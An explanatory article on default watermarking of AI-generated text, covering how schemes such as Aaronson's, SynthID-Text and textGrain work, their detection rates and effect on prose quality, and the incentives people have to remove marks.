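# Marking AI-generated text by default: whether it makes machine writing traceable, and what that changes for online trust

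## What it means to mark machine-written text

Provenance marking means attaching to a piece of content, or building into it, a machine-readable signal of where it came from. Text is difficult to mark. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write prose that readers often cannot tell from a person's, and a page of prose has few places to hide a signal. In August 2026 European law began to require providers to mark the text their models produce, and some of the largest companies now do so by default. Experts disagree about how much this helps someone trace a text's origin.

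Suppose a shopper reads an unsigned review of about 150 words praising a coffee grinder, and wants to know whether an owner wrote it or a seller generated it with a chatbot. If nobody marked the text, she has only the words to go on. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) points out that a generated picture can contain small flaws that software can detect, whereas coherent and mostly grammatical writing may offer no clue at all. She can look for phrases that chatbots favour, read the reviewer's other reviews, or paste the text into software that guesses from style. These checks take time and none of them settles the question, even if the seller did nothing to disguise the text.

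Now suppose the chatbot's provider builds a mark into everything the model writes. When the seller copies the review from the chat window into the shop's form, the mark goes with it. Anyone with access to the provider's detector, a tool that tests text for that provider's watermark, can then check how likely it is that the model produced at least some of the wording. To prevent this, the seller must reword the review thoroughly or get it from a model that leaves no mark. The shopper still needs access to a detector, and she may have to try several because she doesn't know which model the seller used.

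### Three ways of tracing a text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a Q&A from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives the example of a sentence about the weather that breaks off after "cold and". The model would hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and a random number determines which one it writes.

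A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. The provider replaces the random numbers normally used to pick each word with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage matches the pattern. The watermark adds no hidden characters, and the text reads as ordinary prose. The pattern needs entropy, meaning more than one reasonable choice for the next token. After "2 + 2 =" the model has only one good token, so the watermark can't affect the choice. The provider must mark the text and then either test it or let others test it, and its key works only for its own models. The watermark survives copying and pasting because the pattern is in the words themselves. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it may persist through some editing, but heavy editing, paraphrase or translation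 can leave it undetectable.

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file, that records the file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials, which camera makers use as well. Here too the provider must cooperate, by signing the note, but any program that supports the standard can read it without a secret. Because the note is separate from the content, it is lost when the seller copies the text of his review and pastes it into a web form. Whole files also lose their notes easily. An OpenAI help page on its image and audio tools lists uploading, downloading, editing, conversion and sharing among the steps that can strip them. Lecture notes by Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, make the same point with a toy scheme in which the provider uses a secret key to compute a tag from the finished text and then appends it.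 The tag almost never matches a text by accident, but anybody can delete it.

A classifier is software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, without any mark or key. Pangram and GPTZero are well-known examples. Classifiers don't need the provider's cooperation, and they still work on copied and pasted text because the style is in the words. But people share the habits a classifier looks for. Many human writers use em dashes, an example from Mantri and Wang, and a wrong guess can lead to an accusation. Goedecke, a software engineer, observes that a person is much more likely to write like Claude than to reproduce a watermark by accident.

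Opinions differ on whether classifiers will remain useful. Mantri and Wang expect them to become less realistic as machine prose grows closer to human prose. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Aaronson, who devised an early text watermark, says that for now he sends colleagues who suspect their students of cheating to the classifier Pangram. A commenter on his post quotes an explanation of why Pangram works. GPT-2 and GPT-3 imitated human writing in general and were hard to catch, but later training gave models strong preferences in wording, which a classifier can learn. If that is right, text from better models will not necessarily be harder to recognise.

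Srinivasan lists one more approach, in which a provider stores everything its model writes in a database where others can look up texts. A watermark doesn't require the provider to keep a record of every customer's output.

### How often a test is wrong

A watermark detector computes a score for a text and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts that it correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

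*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematical text, because such text leaves less freedom in the choice of words. If the detector works as well on prose about coffee grinders as on prose about psychology, it would miss about one in five marked reviews of the length our shopper is reading, even when the seller had changed nothing.

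A false positive rate of 1% may be low enough for a single review, but a shop that tested 100,000 unmarked reviews would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Srinivasan doubts that 1% is good enough for filtering spam or for use in education, and in 2024 The Decoder, a trade publication, reported the same concern about applying OpenAI's earlier watermark to large volumes of text. A designer can choose a much lower rate. Mantri and Wang define a sound watermark as one that flags any given unmarked text with probability at most 2<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is a number the designer picks; at λ = 20 that is about one in a million. The detector then needs more text, or text with more entropy, to find a real mark, which is a serious problem for short reviews.

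Both rates measure how accurately a detector identifies a mark, not how accurately it identifies who wrote the text. If the seller used a model that never marks its output, a detector that finds no mark is correct, but the shopper has learned very little about who wrote the text.

### What "by default" means

A provider marks text by default if the text is marked without the user doing anything to mark it. Someone who asks the provider's chatbot for a review and posts the answer, for example, would be posting marked text. If users must first switch a feature on, marking is available but is not the default. Anthropic says that supported Claude models mark their text wherever the company offers them. According to Rijo, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that eligible ChatGPT users in the European Union would get the watermark automatically, whereas customers who use its models through its programming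 interface have to turn it on.

Marking by default mainly affects text from people who are careless or indifferent about the mark. Users can still reword the text or use another tool, so not every machine-written text will have a mark. Since most people are indifferent most of the time, default marking could matter a great deal, but it could matter rather little if the people one worries about are careful.

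A second default, on the reader's side, is easier to overlook. Because a watermark is invisible, a shopper who makes no effort sees the same anonymous review she would have seen before. She benefits without effort only if the shop tests incoming reviews and labels or removes some of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently offers its text detector to the general public, so the shop would need permission to use one.

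### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone says that watermarking makes machine writing traceable, they may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Most machine-written text carries a mark when a model produces it.
2. The mark is still found when someone checks.
3. Readers can rely on the result.

The first claim is only about coverage, the share of all machine-written text that is marked when it is produced. Coverage depends on which providers mark their output and on how much text comes from other models, including open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and change them. The second claim depends on the length of the text, what people did to it after the model wrote it, and whether the person checking it has a detector. The third claim is about whether a reader who sees "mark found" or "no mark found" will draw a true conclusion about what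 she cares about.

The first two can hold while the third fails. Suppose, using invented and generous figures, that 95% of machine-written reviews carry a mark and that a shop's detectors find 95% of those marks. About 90% of machine-written reviews would then be flagged, and about one in ten would pass. The ones that pass would probably not be a random sample, because a seller who orders fake reviews by the hundred has more reason than anyone to pick an unmarked model. They would include more than their share of the reviews a shopper wants to avoid, so a clean result would reassure her less than it would if they were random. The blogger Mowshowitz, who favours watermarking, says his main worry is a related one, that people who remove the mark can point to the clean result in their defence.

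A positive result can mislead her as well. The reviewer might really own the grinder, but have written about it in Portuguese and had Claude translate the review into English. Anthropic confirms that such a translation carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. The detector would correctly find the watermark, but the shopper would be wrong to dismiss the review as a fake. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same possibility for press releases that people draft and then have Claude clean up, translate or format. The risk is smaller than this suggests for light corrections, because a proofread text is almost entirely in the writer's own words and may contain too few of Claude's for the pattern to register. But Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited.

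A strong positive result on a long passage is good evidence that a certain company's model processed the words, but it doesn't show whether an honest customer stood behind the review, which is what the shopper wanted to know. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes this point with a researcher who has Claude put hard-won ideas into fluent English, and whose paper then carries the same kind of mark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude produced from nothing.

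### Where the practice came from

Aaronson worked out his scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and believes it was the first proposal for watermarking a language model's output. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it, but the company's leadership decided against deploying it, mostly for fear of losing customers. An OpenAI survey from April 2023 gave that fear some basis. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not, according to a report quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). Google DeepMind went ahead with a related method, SynthID, and has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. The European Union's AI Act then made marking a legal duty for providers from 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet it. Anthropic followed that month and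 OpenAI in October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* cautions that text watermarking remains an early technology "with significant limitations".

Srinivasan and Mowshowitz hold that marking is worth doing even though a determined person can defeat it, because it makes hiding that a machine wrote the text take more effort than most people will make. Willison argued in 2024 that marking is ineffective and puts the providers who adopt it at a disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat can use a model that does not watermark.

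## How a text watermark works

Aaronson's 2022 scheme is the easiest text watermark to follow, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all build on it in their own methods. The amount of text a detector needs and the quality of the prose both depend on how the watermark uses its key to choose each word.

### Choosing a word with a secret key

Take the sentence about the weather that breaks off after "cold and", and suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1. Ordinarily the sampler, a small program that works on the model's probabilities, draws one of the three words in those proportions. Aaronson's sampler does the following instead:

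1. It runs the secret key, the last few tokens and each candidate token through a pseudorandom function. The results look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same result. Each candidate i gets a number r<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1.
2. It raises each number to the power 1/p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability for that candidate.
3. It writes the candidate with the largest result.

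If the key gives 0.50 to "overcast", 0.80 to "grey" and 0.70 to "windy", the results are about 0.31, 0.48 and 0.03. The sampler picks "grey" because it has the highest result, even though the model rated "overcast" twice as likely. It would have picked "windy" only if the key had given that word a number above 0.93, and a word with a probability of one in 10,000 only if its number had been above 0.9999.

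The exponent ensures that each word wins with probability p<sub>i</sub>. The chance that r<sub>i</sub><sup>1/p<sub>i</sub></sup> is below some value x is x<sup>p<sub>i</sub></sup>. For candidate i to win with the value x, its own result must equal x, which has probability density p<sub>i</sub>x<sup>p<sub>i</sub>−1</sup>, and every other result must be below x. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p<sub>i</sub>, so the chance that all their results are below x is x<sup>1−p<sub>i</sub></sup>. Multiplying the two gives p<sub>i</sub>, whatever x is, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives p<sub>i</sub> again. Over many contexts, the sampler therefore still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, "grey" 30% and "windy" 10%.

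The number r depends only on the key, the few preceding tokens and the token itself, so someone with the key can recompute it for every token of a finished text without the prompt or the model. The detector also works on an excerpt, such as the middle of a ChatGPT answer. Removing the prompt and the opening changes the probabilities of the remaining words, but the detector doesn't use those probabilities. When a reader of his blog raised this case, Aaronson replied that it was the main technical problem his scheme solved, because the scheme favours certain short sequences of tokens whatever the prompt was. Only the first few tokens of the excerpt go unscored, since the tokens before them are missing.

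### Testing a text

In text written without the key, the recomputed numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In marked text they tend to be closer to 1, because the sampler favoured tokens with large numbers. The detector measures this tendency by giving each token a score of ln(1/(1−r)), which rises steeply as r approaches 1. A token with r = 0.5 scores 0.69, one with r = 0.8 scores 1.61, and one with r = 0.99 scores 4.61.

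If r is evenly spread, the score exceeds a value s with probability e<sup>−s</sup>. This is the exponential distribution, whose mean and variance are both 1, so the scores in an unmarked text of n tokens should total about n, with a standard deviation of √n.

In marked text the average depends on how open the choice was. When two tokens each have probability ½, both exponents are 2 and the sampler simply picks the token with the larger r. The score is then the larger of two exponential variables, which averages 1 + ½ = 1.5. More generally, the r of a winning token of probability p behaves like the largest of 1/p random numbers, and its score averages the harmonic number H(1/p) = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + p. A token that wins against nine equally likely rivals scores 2.93 on average. A token that was certain scores H(1) = 1, the same as in unmarked text. (Where 1/p is not a whole number, the harmonic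 number has a standard extension that involves Euler's constant, which is why that constant turned up in Aaronson's early talks on the subject.)

Suppose every step of a 200-token text, about the length of our shopper's review, is an even choice between two tokens. If the text is marked, its expected total score is 300. An unmarked text would total about 200, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so the marked text scores about 7 standard deviations above chance. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high.

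Real prose offers fewer open choices. If only one step in five is an even choice and the rest are certain, the expected total falls to 220, just 1.4 standard deviations above chance. About one unmarked text in twelve would score at least that high, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would find only about one in six marked texts. More text helps slowly, because the excess grows with n and the noise with √n. With the same share of even choices, a text needs about 1,600 tokens (1,200 words) to score 4 standard deviations above chance, which roughly one unmarked text in 20,000 would reach. Rijo reports an 80% detection rate for OpenAI's watermark at 200 tokens, which falls between these two cases, although that watermark uses a different scheme.

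Because the designer knows the distribution for unmarked text in advance, she can calculate a threshold for any false positive rate without collecting samples of human writing, which the makers of a classifier can't do. The calculation assumes that the numbers are independent, but they aren't when a text repeats itself. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, warns about tables, boilerplate methods sections and citation lists. The same few tokens recur there, so the key produces the same numbers again, and the total differs from n by more than √n would suggest. A common remedy is to count each context once. OpenAI's detector scores only the first occurrence, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026).

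### How much choice a text contains

Entropy measures how open a choice is. For a step with probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, it equals −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub> bits. An even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy and an average excess score of 0.5. A choice split 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits and an average excess score of about 0.26, and a certain token has 0 for both. The signal therefore roughly follows the entropy.

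Entropy depends on the model as well as the subject matter. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that larger or more advanced models tend to have less uncertainty about the next token, and that training on human ratings can reduce it further. A better model can therefore leave a weaker watermark in a text of the same length.

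People disagree about how much entropy code contains. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty, since a programmer can name variables freely and write either a+b or b+a. One of his readers replied that formatting tools standardise the spacing in most projects and that models copy the conventions of the surrounding code, which leaves little besides comments and names. Anthropic is closer to the reader's view. It expects code generally to carry less of the mark than prose and mentions comments as a place where the mark can sit, but none of the three gives measurements.

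### Tournaments, lists and undetectable marks

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps the secret key and the window of preceding tokens, but replaces Aaronson's single comparison with a knockout tournament. In Dathathri and colleagues' three-round illustration, the key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary in each round. The sampler then draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, so in the weather example it might draw "overcast" five times, "grey" twice and "windy" once. It pairs them at random, and the candidate with the higher first-round score in each pair advances, with ties broken by a coin toss. The second round and the final work the same way with their own scores, and the winner of the final becomes the next token.

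Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments. Drawing all the candidates would take more than a billion draws per token, but a program can compute the effect of each round directly. A round with two competitors per match changes a word's probability from p to p(1 + g − G), where g is the word's score for that round and G is the average score of all candidates, weighted by probability. Each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g and G both average ½, and the word's probability averages p across many contexts.

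The detector recomputes the zeros and ones and averages them. Unmarked text averages ½. When two words are equally likely, the first round raises the average to 0.625, and later rounds add less because earlier ones have already reduced the entropy. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more marked texts than Aaronson's method at the same length, and its advantage was greatest where entropy was low. On a small Google model, it increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Putting more than two competitors in each match strengthens the mark, but the word probabilities then no longer average out to the model's original ones.

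An older design, the red-green lists that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the model's word probabilities. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is green and which is red. The sampler adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green word before turning the scores into probabilities. The detector counts green words, which should make up about half of an unmarked text. With a bonus of 2, the sampler picks a green word over an equally likely red one 88% of the time. The distortion doesn't average out over many splits. If the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, the less likely word appears about 17% of the time. According to *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024), the method distorts text, but well-chosen settings can give a strong mark with little loss of quality.

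Aaronson's scheme keeps the odds right at each step, but a user without the key can still notice that sending the same prompt twice gives the same answer, because the same preceding tokens produce the same numbers. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) aim to remove this clue. They require that no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, even if a user sends as many prompts as he likes and chooses each one based on earlier answers.

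One watermarking scheme begins every answer with true randomness and counts the random bits that have gone into the text so far, a total called empirical entropy. Twenty choices between two equally likely words, for example, add 20 bits. Once the total is high enough, the chance that another answer opens in the same way is negligible, and the scheme uses that opening as the seed for marking the rest. The security proof assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. The scheme leaves short or predictable answers unmarked, and an edit to the opening can spoil the mark because the whole opening serves as the seed.

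OpenAI's textGrain also deals with repeated answers, by leaving part of each choice truly random. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block a random score. The sampler favours high-scoring blocks within an "entropy budget", while preserving each word's overall probability. The budget is a set fraction of the entropy at that step. A larger budget gives the key more influence, and a budget of zero leaves no mark. The detector adds up the same kind of logarithmic score as Aaronson's test.

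Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this design makes the mark harder to find. They studied long texts in which few marked tokens survive editing and the model had little choice of next token. For some of these texts, a good test can still find Aaronson's mark, but no test can find textGrain's. They constructed another scheme with the same budget that remains detectable in such a case, and they attribute the loss to the limited size of textGrain's table of random scores rather than to the budget.

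Gemini uses SynthID-Text with two competitors per match. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, according to Blopig. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, offers Aaronson's scheme as an option. A reader of Aaronson's blog, based at Claremont Graduate University, plans to use the scheme to check that students did their assignments with the laboratory's model rather than another. None of the three large providers uses plain red-green lists or the scheme of Christ and colleagues.

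### Whether marking makes the prose worse

When Anthropic announced its watermark, the blogger John Gruber objected that it would degrade Claude's writing. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so even "leaped at the chance" and "jumped at the opportunity" differ slightly. He wants a model to choose the best word every time. He says a watermark must sometimes make a worse word more likely, so by definition it makes the text worse to some degree.

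Gruber describes the method as a choice between green and red words. His argument has some merit against red-green lists, which do make less likely words more common, but it doesn't apply to Aaronson's scheme or to SynthID-Text with two competitors. In our example, the sampler passes over "overcast" 40% of the time without a watermark, and neither of these schemes changes that rate. Aaronson replied that there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, only a range of possible documents from which the sampler drew one.

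Other writers made the same point with simpler examples. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* uses a short passage about a cold day, where a breeze may be "light" or "gentle" and the streets "quiet" or "still". Such choices give the passage 128 versions, and the key only determines which one the reader gets. Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* compares watermarking to reversing the digits of a random number, which leaves it just as random.

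In a follow-up quoted by a commenter on Aaronson's post, Gruber allowed that marking might leave quality unchanged but thought it highly unlikely. He could not see how word choice could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. The watermark does affect which answer a user receives, but that answer is as likely to be better as worse, because the key's numbers are unrelated to how good a word is. The signal lies in the match between the words and the key, which a reader can't see without the key.

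This reply answers only part of the complaint. If "grey" and "overcast" really do differ, the sampler was already choosing between them without regard to the difference before anyone added a watermark. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* criticizes companies for treating words as interchangeable and being unable to judge writing, which is a criticism of how language models write in general. A sampler could always take the most probable word, but models then tend to give the same response each time, and one of Aaronson's readers adds that people generally consider such output worse. Gruber also finds it offensive that anything except his own needs should influence text that a model writes for him, and calculations about probabilities don't answer that objection.

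### What the tests found

The calculation describes an ideal watermark, but Google has also tested one in a working product, its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the range expected by chance.

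Gruber calls this evidence worthless, because nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for naming bananas instead of pineapple. He is right that the buttons are a crude measure. They would have revealed a watermark that made Gemini noticeably less helpful, but perhaps not one that made its style slightly duller. Google's second test addresses his objection better. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side for 3,000 questions that called for simple explanations, and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. But the answers came from Gemma 7B, a small model, and raters who judge explanations may not read as closely as Gruber does. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

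Goedecke ran an independent test, described in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. He had an open-weight Qwen model answer ten questions three times each, marked one of the three answers to each question with SynthID-Text, and invited readers to pick it out. Guessing would average 3.33 out of 10. The first 278 participants averaged 3.92, with a suspicious cluster of scores at 6. The marked answer came first in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option scored 6. After he reshuffled the answers, 73 people averaged 3.4.

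The quiz later reached about 4,700 responses with an average score of 3.44, slightly above the 3.33 expected from guessing. With that many responses, the difference is too large to put down to luck. Goedecke suspects that some people clicked the first option throughout, which would now score 4. About one in six participants would have to do this to explain the whole difference, though a milder preference for the first option would have a similar effect. Even if real detection explained all of it, readers would be picking the marked answer 34.4% of the time instead of 33.3%. The quiz measures whether people can recognise the mark, which is not quite the same as whether the writing is worse, but a watermark that regularly forced bad words into the text should have been easier to spot.

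### Repeated contexts and zero temperature

The watermark preserves each word's probability on average over many random numbers, but this guarantee weakens when the same context recurs. If a long answer repeats a phrase, the key favours the same continuation each time, and the text can fall into a loop. Dathathri and colleagues prevent this by switching the watermark off whenever the preceding four tokens have already been used as a context in the same answer.

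Repetition across answers is harder to deal with. Someone who asks ten times for a coffee grinder slogan wants ten different slogans, but Aaronson's scheme tends to produce identical outputs for identical prompts. SynthID-Text reduces the problem without removing it. In the setting Google tested, each individual answer is as probable as it would be without the watermark, but a set of answers is less varied. The sampler can store contexts from earlier answers and leave those unmarked too, but this takes some extra computation and makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. Blopig suggests measuring the effect for scientists who generate many candidate sequences and then score them. Google's ratings and Goedecke's quiz could not have revealed this loss of variety, because neither involved comparing several marked answers to the same prompt.

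The watermark also requires some randomness in how the sampler picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much. Low values concentrate the probability on the leading candidates, and at zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the key can't affect the choice. Dathathri and colleagues state that SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero, so a customer who can set it to zero can get unmarked text from a model that normally marks its output. To mark that text as well, the provider would sometimes have to use a less probable token, and Gruber's objection would then apply.

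## The case that marking reverses the burden of effort

The main argument for marking by default is that the seller has to work to hide where the review came from, instead of leaving our shopper to do all the work of tracing it.

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Aaronson said that he wanted to make it "much harder" to pass off GPT's output as human writing, but that enough effort would defeat his marking scheme. He still thought it worth building because most of the harmful uses he could think of depend on hiding GPT's role, as when a student hands in a generated essay as his own or a propagandist fills blogs with comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that trolls who impersonated people on his blog had partly inspired the idea. Making concealment harder would hinder all of these people, but it would do nothing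 about text that is harmful even when everyone knows a machine wrote it.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most machine-written text comes from a few providers, who are able to mark it.
2. Marking costs those providers almost nothing.
3. Most users never try to remove the mark.
4. Therefore most machine-written text becomes traceable, and hiding its origin becomes a deliberate act.

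The first premise is that a rule binding a few firms reaches most users, because a handful of companies run the popular chatbots. Srinivasan expects watermarking to work mainly for popular commercial models. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) shows that the company extended its marks from images to audio in July, before it began marking text. The share of text that comes from models that leave no mark depends on the market.

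The computing side of the second premise is easy to settle. Anthropic says its watermark produces no extra tokens, barely affects speed and leaves the price unchanged. The effect on sales is harder to judge. OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested that marking alone could drive customers to a rival. But another survey it commissioned that month found four-to-one support worldwide for a tool that detects AI text, according to the report that Willison quotes. People can support detection in general and still avoid a product that makes their own use of AI detectable.

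Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem, since each company fears acting first. He had hoped California would solve it by requiring watermarks, but the state's law covered only audiovisual content. European law has now done much of what he wanted. Mowshowitz points out that a customer who leaves Claude to avoid the watermark gains less if ChatGPT has one too. The law also affects users outside Europe, because Anthropic applies the watermark everywhere, having no durable way to limit it to one region.

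The third premise rests mostly on the impressions of people who have watched the behaviour they describe. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson says that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work". A commenter in *Watermarking considered overrated?*, a 2023 thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks many spammers are unsophisticated and would leave a watermark in place even if spam filters looked for it. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody uses the classifier Pangram to test and revise a text until it passes as human, though anyone could.

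### Less hiding and clearer intent

Supporters expect marking to lead fewer people to hide their use of AI. A student who knows that his essay carries a mark may acknowledge the chatbot or write the essay himself. He may also reword the chatbot's entire answer, which Mowshowitz counts as a success too. Anthropic also says that a text is arguably no longer AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. This reasoning suits a school, which sets essays so that students will do the writing. It doesn't help our shopper, because a fake review is still fake after the seller rewords it by hand.

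The other benefit is that marking provides evidence about the intentions of people who hide their use of AI anyway. Without marks, a student who forgot to mention the chatbot, one who didn't know the rule and one who meant to deceive all hand in the same kind of essay, and none of them has to do anything to hide where it came from. If the essay is marked by default, the deceiver has to remove the mark. Mowshowitz says removing a mark shows "consciousness of guilt" and is far worse than using AI in the first place.

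A school could therefore treat a student who pastes in an AI answer as careless, but one who first strips out the watermark as dishonest. An editor might forgive a contributor who forgot to mention Claude, but not one who had run the article through a tool for removing marks. In a court case that depends on whether someone meant to deceive, deliberately removing the mark is stronger evidence than failing to mention the AI.

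It is hard to prove that a student removed a mark. A text that has lost its mark looks the same to a detector as one that never had one, so the school needs other evidence, such as a saved chat or a confession. Mowshowitz expects classifiers to keep flagging such essays, but if a classifier flags an essay and no detector finds a watermark, the classifier may be wrong. The student may also have used a model that leaves no marks, or reworded the answer because he disliked its style. The intent argument is more useful for judging someone known to have removed a mark than for finding people who have.

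Mowshowitz thinks schools demand too much proof in any case. He argues that a university needn't be as certain as a criminal court, because nobody goes to prison for a generated essay. A lower standard would catch more evaders, but it would also put students with one of those innocent explanations at greater risk.

### When evasion is worth the trouble

Suppose evading costs a student c. If he leaves the mark in, there is a chance q that someone catches him, and he then loses L. If evasion always works and he cares only about these costs, he evades when

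c < q × L.

Someone hiding his use of AI might need 10 minutes to remove the mark, and getting caught might be as bad for him as losing 600 minutes. If leaving the mark in gives him a 1% chance of getting caught, his expected loss is 6 minutes, so removing it isn't worth the effort. At 5%, his expected loss is 30 minutes, and removing it is worthwhile. The break-even chance is 10/600, or one in 60.

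The chance q depends on how often people test texts as well as on how good the detector is. With a detection rate of 80%, our student would reach his break-even point when teachers tested about one essay in 48. Many texts must be tested far less often than that. Most people still have no way to test for Claude's mark, as Stellman notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). Users therefore have little reason to remove the mark, but leaving it in also rarely exposes anyone. This could change for text that is already public. A person who posts a marked article today has to guess who will be able to test it in five years, provided the company still runs a detector for that key.

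The break-even chance of getting caught falls as the stakes rise. If evasion takes 10 minutes, someone who would lose an hour by getting caught gains from evading only if the chance of that is above one in six, while for someone who would lose 100 hours the threshold is one in 600. The case for marking is therefore strongest for casual messages and routine web pages, and weaker for a dissertation or a propaganda campaign. Srinivasan expects watermarks to have limited use in high-stakes settings that call for quick decisions, such as misinformation during an election or a disaster, because malicious actors can choose a model that leaves no mark.

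Wider checking also strengthens the motive to evade. If 1,000 students have marked essays to hand in, face the trade-off above, and each have a 1% chance of getting caught with the mark left in, none of them evades and the school catches about 10. If the chance rises to 5%, all of them should evade, and the school catches nobody. But some real students would need an hour to remove the mark, and others have never heard of it. If half of them evaded at the higher rate, the school would still catch about 25. It would catch fewer than before only if more than 80% evaded. More checking can therefore catch more people overall while missing most of the careful ones.

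Effort per text also matters less to someone who produces text in bulk. If our seller spends ten hours setting up software that rewords 10,000 reviews, evasion takes him 3.6 seconds per review. A student with one essay can't spread the effort across many texts.

Punishing concealment more heavily can offset some of this. Suppose 1% of evaders get caught anyway, through a classifier or a saved chat, and the school gives them four times the usual penalty, equivalent to 2,400 minutes. Evasion now takes 10 minutes of work and carries an expected penalty of 24 minutes, for a total of 34. Leaving the mark in carries a 5% chance of getting caught and an expected penalty of only 30 minutes, so the student leaves it in. The heavier penalty deters him only if the school can prove that he removed the mark.

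The inequality also leaves out two honest options, admitting AI use and writing the text oneself. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic study of people who publish content on platforms, includes disclosure among the choices. Creators weigh how their audience will react and how strictly the platform enforces its rules, and the same content can draw very different responses depending on whether the creator disclosed the AI use, concealed it or had the platform detect it. If our student's teacher accepts a note saying "I used Claude", the student can write one in less than 10 minutes and has no reason to evade. If the note earns him a zero, his honest alternative is to spend perhaps five hours writing the essay, and 10 minutes of evasion would save him most of that time. Marking is more likely to make people open about AI when the penalty for disclosure is small.

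### Uses that need no reader

A watermark can be useful even when nobody doubts a particular text. *Fingerprinting AI to prevent spam*, a post on a personal blog, proposes that search engines, email services and online shops use marks to filter out machine-written text, or to rank it lower if they don't want to remove it. Their users would benefit without running a detector themselves, and a filter that missed half the marked spam would still spare them the other half.

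By the reasoning above, though, spam filtering gives people an especially strong motive to evade detection. A filter tests every message, and spammers can spread the effort of evasion over thousands of them. The LessWrong commenter's view that many wouldn't bother is a claim about how spammers behave, which can't be derived from the inequality. Srinivasan adds that spammers may find it harder to distribute text than to write it. If so, identifying machine text would do less to stop them. A filter that penalises all marked text would also demote an honest shopkeeper's product descriptions if she had a chatbot translate them.

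Keeping machine text out of training data avoids most of these problems. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and a model trained repeatedly on machine output can become less capable and produce less varied text, an effect known as model collapse. Companies therefore have their own reason to recognise marked text. One contributor to the LessWrong thread adds that a model that learns to predict text written by other AI systems might imitate a dangerous one.

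Most authors lose nothing if a developer leaves their page out of a training set. L in the inequality is then zero, so being left out gives them no reason to evade. A marketer who wants future models to recommend his coffee grinder is an exception. Mistakes also do little harm, because a developer who wrongly discards 1% of human-written pages only ends up with a slightly smaller collection. By contrast, a school that wrongly flags 1% of honest students has accused people of cheating.

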